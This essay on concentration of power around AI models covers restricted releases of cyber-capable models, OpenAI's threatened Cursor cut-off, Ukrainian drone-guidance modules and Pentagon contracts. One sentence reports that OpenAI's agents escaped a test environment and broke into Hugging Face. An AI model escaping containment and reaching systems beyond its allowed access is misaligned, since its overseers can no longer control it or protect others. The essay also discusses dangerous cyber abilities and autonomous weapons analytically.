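A nurse who has to approve insurance requests can refuse one, ask for changes or report that the system is treating patients badly. Restricted workflows preserve this influence inside a company. But when the company checks only some cases, fewer people have it, since reviewing a fifth of the cases takes roughly a fifth as many reviewers. Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which cases reviewers see. A manager who wanted fewer objections could lower the threshold so that fewer cases reach reviewers, without overruling or dismissing anyone.

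Outside the company, model suppliers gain power. Almost all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues point out that a price rise, an outage or a new safety fault at one supplier could therefore affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between suppliers, which reduces the risk.

That choice is worth less if switching is difficult. Pan and colleagues found that even without fine-tuning, a team's instructions and tests can become fitted to one model's behaviour. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its workflows. Moving to a competitor's model could break them too.

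Customers can depend on a supplier even when its fees are low. If the model costs 20 cents per request and saves $20 of a nurse's time, the supplier could charge ten times as much and the hospital would still gain. The price stays low because the hospital could switch to another supplier. While a nurse can stop a single request, a supplier that withdraws its model can stop all of them until the hospital has adapted its workflow to another model.

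## Who may use a general-purpose model in full: restricted releases and Cursor

A hospital whose supplier withdraws a model may be able to switch to another. It has less choice if only a few models can do the work and their developers decide which customers may use them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved customers use some of their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI also announced it would stop supplying Cursor, a popular programming product, after a competitor bought it.

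### One model, two sets of permissions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a flaw in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

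Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Mythos, a general-purpose model, to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A developer probably couldn't remove that ability in training without also making the model worse at programming. It is easier to restrict who uses the model, or which requests it will answer.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and later developed a parallel line of models, Claude Fable, for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, mainly cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted.

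OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber ability under its own safety rules. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it would release the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, but it planned to loosen the safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

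| 2026 | Model | Who could use its advanced cyber abilities | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
| From June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners, then nobody, then a set of US organisations | Anthropic, then the US government, then both |
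| September | GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | OpenAI |
| October | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Security teams that qualify for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

The safeguards seem to make the model only slightly less useful to ordinary users. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Its comparison gives no Fable score for the two cybersecurity tests, where the difference should be much larger.

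In the same comparison, Opus 5.5, which the public can buy, scored 67.6% on one of the cyber tests when Anthropic switched off its safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. Opus also did better on the other test, by 81.3% to 78.3%. Anyone who got around the public model's safeguards would therefore have had a model that was better at hacking than the one Anthropic was restricting.

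### What a head start is worth

The safety argument for these limits is that attackers can use a new model faster than defenders can. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that Mythos could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find it, write and test a fix, and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. Anthropic gave defenders the model first to offset this advantage.

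Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The main difficulty was now checking, reporting and correcting them. For example, if engineers can correct 100 of the 500 flaws a model finds each month, 2,400 will remain uncorrected after six months. A list of those flaws would be very useful to a thief, which is one reason to require partners to have good security.

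Companies outside the programme benefit from some of this work. When Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a regional hospital may depend on booking software that only a few hospitals use, and no partner has much reason to examine it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. By June, Anthropic had offered a place to about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand it expects to need the tools.

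The head start is also temporary. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI judged Astra's cyber abilities critical in September, before that period began in December.

### Anthropic chooses the defenders

Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would cause a catastrophe. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners work in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, health care and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

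These are sensible criteria, but they leave a private company deciding who gets a powerful ability. Suppose two firms process card payments, and only the larger one qualifies. The larger firm can find and fix its flaws months before its competitor, then advertise itself as the safer choice. This could happen without Anthropic intending it, and the smaller firm's customers have no say in the criteria. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn more broadly in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that companies can use the techniques that keep AI models safe to enforce any rule they like on their users, legitimate or not.

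Anthropic also has commercial ties to some of the participants it chose. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell participants access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, which is 68% less. Many more companies could afford the model at that price, so Anthropic's approval matters more than the cost.

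A restricted release was probably the safest choice available in April. A general release would have given attackers the model at once, and keeping it inside Anthropic would have left thousands of flaws unfixed until somebody else found them. But these reasons for restricting access don't imply that Anthropic should have chosen the recipients alone.

Anthropic partly accepts this. It discussed the model with US officials, promised a public report within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over the work. Six months later, Anthropic was still running the expanded programme itself. It has announced no way for rejected applicants to appeal.

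The US government proved to have more power than these informal discussions suggested. Its export control directive ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version with safeguards. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with official approval. The government could therefore overrule the company, but it answers to American voters and has its own interest in hacking foreign computers. A water company in another country, for example, had no say in either decision.

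Anthropic also monitors the customers it approves. By default, it keeps what they send to Mythos models, and the replies, for 30 days to check for misuse. This may help it catch a customer who attacks somebody, but it may also give one company temporary records of unfixed flaws in many of the world's most important systems. Anthropic plans to let customers keep this material on their own infrastructure, where automatic monitoring would check it. That would reduce the risk, but Anthropic would still set the rules.

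### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can ask AI models to write and change software. It is a specialised product that relies heavily on general-purpose models from several developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* says that Elon Musk's company SpaceX formed a partnership with Cursor in April 2026, under which it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX decided in June to buy, and completed the purchase on 14 August. It had already absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, so a direct competitor of OpenAI now owned one of OpenAI's customers.

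Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. It proposed to cut off Cursor on 12 November, which it said was the most notice the contract allowed, and it would not supply new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not trust SpaceX to obey OpenAI's terms of service. It also says that after Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI.

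OpenAI also pointed to Musk's testimony. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, using their output to train its own. OpenAI's terms forbid this, and OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar. A supplier has good reason to worry about distillation, because it can see a customer's requests but not whether the customer later uses the answers to train a competing model, which could help to replace the supplier.

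OpenAI's other stated reason was safety. It said more capable AI gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, which it had not yet released. It was cautious because its agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. But he said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Claude models accounted for a large share, so a cut-off by Anthropic would have been far more serious for Cursor. Anthropic promised to supply more computing for those models.

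Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could have kept using them in Cursor with a personal key, a code that charges each request to the programmer's own OpenAI account. They could also have gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. These routes were less convenient. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's features work only with models that Cursor supplies.

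Cursor had also begun to develop its own models. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It then helped SpaceX train Grok 4.5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Grok 4.5 was available on every Cursor plan from its release in July, though not yet in the European Union. Cursor could still offer these models if a supplier left, but developing them gave its suppliers another reason to treat it as a competitor.

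### Why the cut-off never happened

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

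OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections over how customers could use its models and their output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The protections are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they would prevent distillation or only forbid it again.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats several unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and may not have wanted to lose revenue from a popular product. SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for that product and may not have wanted it to offer customers fewer models. SpaceX might also have hoped that OpenAI would rent computing from its data centres, as Anthropic reportedly does for $1.25 billion a month.

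The original contract suggests a simpler explanation. It let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. If OpenAI wanted better terms from SpaceX, it had to give notice before the deadline or lose much of its bargaining power. OpenAI may have been willing to leave in August and still preferred the agreement it could get in December.

This makes the safety reason difficult to judge. OpenAI cited its responsibility for Astra when it refused to supply Cursor, then supplied Astra to the same product under the same owner. The companies credited technical progress, and the new protections may have solved the problem, but safety may never have been the main obstacle. A supplier might refuse a customer because it worries about misuse or because it wants to weaken a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered because the terms are secret.

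### When a supplier gains by refusing a customer

OpenAI sells its own programming agent, Codex, which competes with Cursor. Before the reversal, the market research company IDC (2026) argued that the cut-off would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Whether the cut-off would have been profitable for OpenAI depends on where Cursor's customers would have gone.

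Let w be the supplier's profit from each customer who uses its model through someone else's product, and r its profit from a customer who uses its own. If a fraction s of those customers move to the supplier's product after a cut-off, and the rest leave, the supplier gains when

s × r > w

Suppose 100 programmers use OpenAI's models through Cursor, and OpenAI earns a monthly profit of $4 from each of them but would earn $16 from each who switched to a Codex subscription. Cutting off Cursor would increase OpenAI's profit if more than 25 of them switched.

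| What the 100 programmers do | OpenAI's monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Continue as before, with no cut-off | $400 |
| 10 move to Codex and 90 choose another company's model in Cursor | $160 |
| 40 move to Codex and 60 choose another company's model | $640 |
| 10 move to Codex, 60 use personal keys in Cursor and 30 choose another company's model | $400 |

A product's best protection is therefore a good substitute for each model it offers. If programmers can replace a GPT model with Claude from the same menu, few will leave for Codex, and OpenAI loses money by withdrawing its models. Cursor's figure of 5% suggests it had such substitutes. However, the programmers who still chose OpenAI's models may have been the most attached to them, and so the most likely to follow them to Codex.

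Personal keys make a cut-off less disruptive for programmers, but they also reduce the supplier's losses, because it still collects fees from people who use them. In the last row, OpenAI loses nothing by ending the contract, even though only ten programmers switch to Codex.

The formula covers only immediate profits. A supplier may accept a loss now to slow a competitor or prevent distillation. It may also hesitate to drop a client for fear of losing others. A start-up that sees a supplier drop a client after nearly four years has reason to use several suppliers from the start, or to avoid that one.

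Anthropic had faced a similar choice in 2025 with Windsurf, another AI code editor. That June, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

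Anthropic acted before any sale and gave only days of notice, whereas OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor and gave 76 days. Anthropic's Kaplan spoke openly about competition, while OpenAI emphasised broken contracts. In both cases the supplier reacted to a new or expected owner, not to anything the product's users had done, and programmers had to plan for losing a tool they relied on.

Anthropic treated SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, differently. It promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, although SpaceX's Grok models compete with Claude and Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. If Anthropic does pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, it depends on SpaceX for computing, and SpaceX depends on Anthropic for models. Both have a reason to continue because either could hurt the other by withdrawing, a protection that a small company lacks if it only rents a model.

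Cursor gained this kind of bargaining power by joining a company that develops models, but it lost its independence. SpaceX now decides which models appear in the product and which one customers see first. It says it will support a variety of other companies' models. If it later made Grok the default, or charged rivals to include their models, OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on a competitor to reach customers through Cursor.

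### How few suppliers, and how far behind the open models are

The danger to products like Cursor grows as the number of model developers shrinks. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable general-purpose models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. They advised competition authorities to stop such a monopoly from spreading into the products that depend on the models.

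The market is not yet a monopoly, as the three closed suppliers that dominate business use compete hard with each other. Their combined share can mislead about how much a customer depends on any one of them. OpenAI was one of the three, yet it mattered little to Cursor because other suppliers were available in the same editor. A product whose instructions and tests fit only one model could be far more exposed, even in a market with ten suppliers. No public figures seem to show how many programmers changed models or editors between August and December, so the effect of the threat on switching remains unknown.

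Switching may become harder as agents take on more of their users' affairs. Kapoor and colleagues expect that separate agents for email, shopping and investment will eventually merge, from the user's point of view, into one assistant that handles nearly everything online. After several years, it would have so much information about its user that a new assistant would seem useless by comparison. Leaving it would mean starting again, whereas a programmer can change the model in a code editor from a menu. Large technology companies have an advantage because they already have users and records of how those users work, and they can buy promising newcomers.

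They propose agents that serve only their users and run on the user's own hardware or in a private, encrypted cloud. This would require capable models that the large platforms do not own, public access to computing, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Companies like Cursor similarly need a model that no competitor can take away.

Open models such as Kimi K2.5 come closest to this, since Moonshot cannot take back a copy that Cursor has downloaded, but they are less capable than the best closed models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, with 58 points. The best open model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account, about a fifth less. That gap doesn't convert directly into months of lag, and it matters more for a long, difficult programming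 job than for completing a line of code.

Politics may also limit the choice. The leading open models are Chinese, and two US House committees spent months investigating American companies' use of them. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out. The committees concluded that the United States has no open model that can compete on price and performance. They recommended a national effort to develop some and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts. If American companies abandon Chinese models before good American open models exist, they will depend more on the closed suppliers.

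Better open models would also undermine the restrictions on Mythos and Astra. Anthropic can refuse customers, monitor requests and block dangerous answers because its model runs on its own computers or those of its cloud partners. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its safeguards. An open model as capable as Mythos would end a code editor's dependence on model suppliers and let the regional hospital check its own booking software for flaws. Attackers could use it to find the same flaws, so the hospital's safety would depend on how many its defenders had already fixed.

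## Ukraine's drone-guidance modules

A code editor can use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, but an attack drone needs AI most when jamming has cut its radio link, so its model has to run on board. In Ukraine this is usually a narrow model that runs on a cheap chip and keeps the drone heading for a target that a pilot has picked.

### The last 500 metres

Drones now carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Many carry explosives and blow up when they hit.

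Jammers drown out the radio link between pilot and drone by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote for the American policy institute CSIS after dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. The pilot therefore loses the link as the drone nears the target, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

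A guidance module steers the drone through the final stretch of its flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one called TFL-1, which consists of a camera and a small computer board and fits where the drone's front camera usually goes. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch. A red square then appears around the target and the module takes control. One algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network (a model that learns patterns from examples) keeps updating the target's outline. If the pilot locks onto the target before the drone enters the jammer's range, the drone can finish the approach without a link to the pilot.

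NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot locked on to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The TFL-1 guidance module can steer a drone this way over the last 500 metres.

Simpler modules follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, The Fourth Law's main improvement was a model that recognises the target itself and so can follow it through shadows and trees.

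### Why the makers chose small models

A general-purpose model in a data centre could interpret the scene far better, but a jammed drone cannot connect to it. The onboard computer has to be light and able to analyse video as it arrives. It also has to be cheap, because it will usually be destroyed with the drone within minutes. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent gives about $70.

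Ukrainian developers began with the idea of a "huge mega-platform" that would do everything, Bondar told Breaking Defense for *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. They gradually learned that they could train useful models on very small datasets, and that small models were much cheaper and easier to update.

Small models were also more accurate. The defence ministry's AI team, Avengers, found that several specialised models analysed drone footage much better than one comprehensive model. A reconnaissance drone sees a tank from high above, while an FPV drone approaches it near the ground, so footage from one may be little use for training a model for the other. The type of camera and the stretch of front also matter.

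Both armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys, so developers often have to retrain their models. Retraining can be fast. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone and can then update every sensor remotely. Changing the hardware takes longer. ZIR, which makes guidance modules, may need several weeks to fit its kit to a new type of drone.

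Most developers keep the fixed cost low by retraining free open models on combat footage. They can spread that cost over many thousands of drones, and no general-purpose model can compete for the job, so this is close to an ideal case under the break-even formula for specialised models.

### How much the modules help

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim follows from the first, so it is not separate evidence. At a 12% hit rate, a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit, and at 75% it needs about 1.3.

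Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the hit rates, but CSIS gives no counts of launches and hits to support them. Some interviewees worked for companies that make such systems. The comparison also starts from a low base. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without a module, so a 75% rate would roughly double their success rather than quadruple it. It is unclear whether the figures cover every launch or only drones that got close enough to lock on.

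UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports the results that soldiers from two units say they had with TFL-1.

| Who used the modules | Hit rate without | Hit rate with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian forces in general, according to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| One brigade, according to The Fourth Law | 20% | 80% | The maker's preliminary results |
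| A military intelligence unit | Not reported | 100% | 10 launches |
| The Nemesis brigade | 50% | At least 50% | 20 launches, 10 with unknown results |

Nemesis could not tell what happened to half of its drones, so the module may have doubled its hit rate or made no difference. One of its engineers said the module aimed very well at vehicles but had trouble locking on to people.

The modules can be worth buying even if they work less well than their makers claim. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, reports The Fourth Law's claim that TFL-1 adds 10% to the cost of a drone. If so, each hit becomes cheaper once the hit rate rises by more than a tenth, for example from 20% to just over 22%. Even if the module added 25% to the cost, a rise from 20% to 25% would offset it. The module also saves training time, since CSIS says soldiers can learn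 to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### From trials to the front line

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using such drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested them for almost two years, called the technology "raw". The cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, and pilots struggled to get quadcopters within range. Russia had similar problems. Video from January 2024 shows one of its Lancet drones locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris.

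The purchase figures support this. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia* reported in December 2024 that Ukraine was making "tens of thousands", but even 50,000 would have been 2.5% of the total.

Use has grown since then, though nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of drones with these modules. The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production in September 2025. The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most frontline drones to have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In January 2026, VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reported that drones under full human control were still numerous and caused most casualties. In June,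 Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported growing evidence that Ukraine was using AI on a large scale to help its pilots.

NPR reported in October 2026 that dozens of units used The Fourth Law's autonomous drone. But Mint had already reported in 2024 that dozens of units were using the technology, so NPR's figure is little evidence of growth. The institute's finding is probably out of date, but Azhnyuk's forecast remains unconfirmed. Ukraine's recent success with drones is not due to AI alone. Analysts who spoke to the Kyiv Independent pointed to better tactics, Russian mistakes and Russia's loss of access to Starlink satellite internet.

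### Does jamming make autonomy inevitable?

Armies can also defeat jamming by using a cable. Some FPV drones unwind a fibre-optic line as they fly, which carries video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar calls this a "much simpler solution" than AI. The cable is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, but the pilot gets a clearer picture and keeps control until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32% of Ukrainian drones used a cable by April 2026, but gives no source for the figure.

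Azhnyuk sees competition with Russia as a stronger reason for autonomy. He told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions on the battlefield and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose, because machines decide in microseconds and human control can take minutes, hours or days. Gwern makes the same argument about competing firms, which have much less at stake. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in autonomy because he sells autonomous drones, but he could still be right about the competitive pressure.

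But in an ordinary FPV strike, the pilot's decision may not cause much delay. If a drone takes ten minutes to reach a target and the pilot takes five seconds to select it, removing the pilot's choice makes the mission less than 1% faster. The shortage of soldiers is a better reason for autonomy, since a pilot who has to guide each drone can't supervise a large number of them. The Kyiv Independent cites a common estimate that Russia has about three times Ukraine's manpower, and Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by 100.

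Speed matters more when drones intercept other drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, and newer versions are faster and can dodge. Ukraine needs interceptors ready across the whole country. Software can respond to a sudden turn or a gust of wind before a distant operator notices it. A mistake in the air is also less likely to kill a civilian than a mistake on a road.

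Some drones already do more than follow a target chosen by a pilot. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report that Ukraine can send the Hornet drone to a rough area more than 100 miles away, where it finds and tracks military targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's approval. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, repeats a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones near Bakhmut chose and attacked targets on their own in an experiment about two years earlier. Nobody seems to have confirmed that claim independently.

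### More autonomy without more generality

None of this requires a general-purpose model. The Hornet is much more autonomous than a drone with TFL-1, but hardly more general. Developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment, and it can look for a supply truck but can't do other kinds of work.

As with Karnofsky's tools, the step that keeps a human in charge of a drone can be easy to remove. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes AURA AI, a module that finds possible targets and draws a rectangle around each. The operator confirms the attack, and the drone carries it out. If the developers removed the confirmation step, the drone would choose and attack targets without further human intervention, which is how the US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon. They could do this without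 changing the vision model.

The Fourth Law plans to reach full autonomy in five stages. It has added guidance for the final approach and intends to add automatic bombing, target selection, navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. Each stage takes over a task from the pilot that specialised software can handle. Even a drone that combined all five, much as Drexler's services can be combined, could only find and attack targets.

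Armies have more use for general AI at headquarters. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) recommends systems based on language models to help commanders combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages. Armed forces have started to buy general-purpose models for such work, and the Pentagon has argued with a supplier over the terms.

### Narrow, but hard to stop

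A TFL-1 module only flies the drone to the selected object, so it is predictable in that respect. It makes the weapon more reliable, but once jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack. If a family's car then pulls up beside the target, the pilot can't see it or turn the drone away, as a pilot connected by cable still could.

The module also does little to limit what a pilot can attack. The Kyiv Independent reports that a pilot can select anything on the screen, whether a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence system. The model's task is narrow, but only orders, training and the laws of war restrict the choice of target.

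If the drone makes that choice, its lack of general understanding becomes more dangerous. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. A more general model might recognise a school bus or a white flag, but it would need a much more powerful computer and could make mistakes that are harder to predict.

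Human control therefore depends mainly on policy. When CSIS published its study, people still made the decision to attack, but Ukrainian law did not define autonomy or autonomous weapons. KSE Institute found in March 2026 that humans were still mostly involved in military AI. The Kyiv Independent considered it out of the question for Ukraine to soon let its longest-range drones choose their own targets, because those drones spend so much time over Russian cities. Judging by the Hornet, Ukraine seems to allow more autonomy on military supply routes, where it expects fewer civilians.

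### Many makers, one main owner of data

Cheap, narrow modules have helped keep drone supply spread among many companies. The Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. A small drone maker doesn't need to develop its own AI, because it can buy a module from The Fourth Law, ZIR or another supplier. A supplier that fails or raises its prices is fairly easy to replace, and it can't withdraw a model already on a drone. Not every supplier is small, however. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) names Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, as one of the key companies bringing AI to the Ukrainian front.

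The state has more influence over these companies than any of them has over it. It tests and approves their products and rewards the units that use them. According to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026), units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on equipment in a government-backed online marketplace. There were 819,737 such hits in 2025. Units choose what to buy, but the government sets the value of each hit. Hubina reports that hits with TFL-1 earn extra points, so the state gives soldiers an incentive to prefer AI guidance.

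The government's greatest advantage is its battlefield data. The defence ministry built a large labelled collection of combat footage, and approved companies can train models on the parts they need. Breaking Defense reports that the data and the training stay on government computers. The companies take away only the finished models, which are encrypted so that Russia can't easily copy them from a captured drone.

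This arrangement makes the market less concentrated in one way, because start-ups can use footage they could never have collected themselves. UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* reports that more than 100 companies had access by June 2026 through the Dataroom, a second secure training platform. But if a company loses access, its model may soon fail to recognise the latest camouflage. Its existing drones would still fly, so the government's control works slowly, through updates. Companies can reduce this dependence by collecting their own footage or using public videos, as ZIR did.

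Foreign governments and companies want the data too. Britain became the first foreign partner to get access in August 2026, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on the data, but *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that it will not leave Ukraine's protected system.

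Ukraine's control may be less complete than this suggests. It set up the Dataroom in January 2026 with the American data company Palantir, and has not published the terms. IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* reports that some Ukrainian soldiers and arms makers fear Palantir will profit from information that Ukrainians died to obtain. Palantir says customers own and control their data, and that it never keeps or uses the data for its own purposes. Elke Schwarz, a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, replies that a company can benefit from processing data without owning it. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't judge what Palantir gains or how hard it would be for Ukraine to replace it.

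Autonomy could also concentrate power inside the army. If one operator could launch a hundred drones that choose their own targets, a commander would no longer need a pilot to agree to each strike. This would be true even if hundreds of small companies had built the drones.

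## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and its dispute with Anthropic

A general-purpose model can both summarise supply reports and help choose bombing targets, whereas a drone-guidance module can only guide a drone towards a target. Because the armed forces don't need a new model to move from supply reports to targeting, a developer that objects to targeting has to rely mainly on its contract. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its officials to stop accepting contract terms that ruled out lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on keeping two such terms, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

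### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the site that the forecasts create a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make them.

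Much of the appeal of general models to the Pentagon comes from economies of scope, because no narrow model could serve so many different jobs. The Pentagon wants all three million of its civilian and military staff to be able to use its AI portal, GenAI.mil. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million had used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

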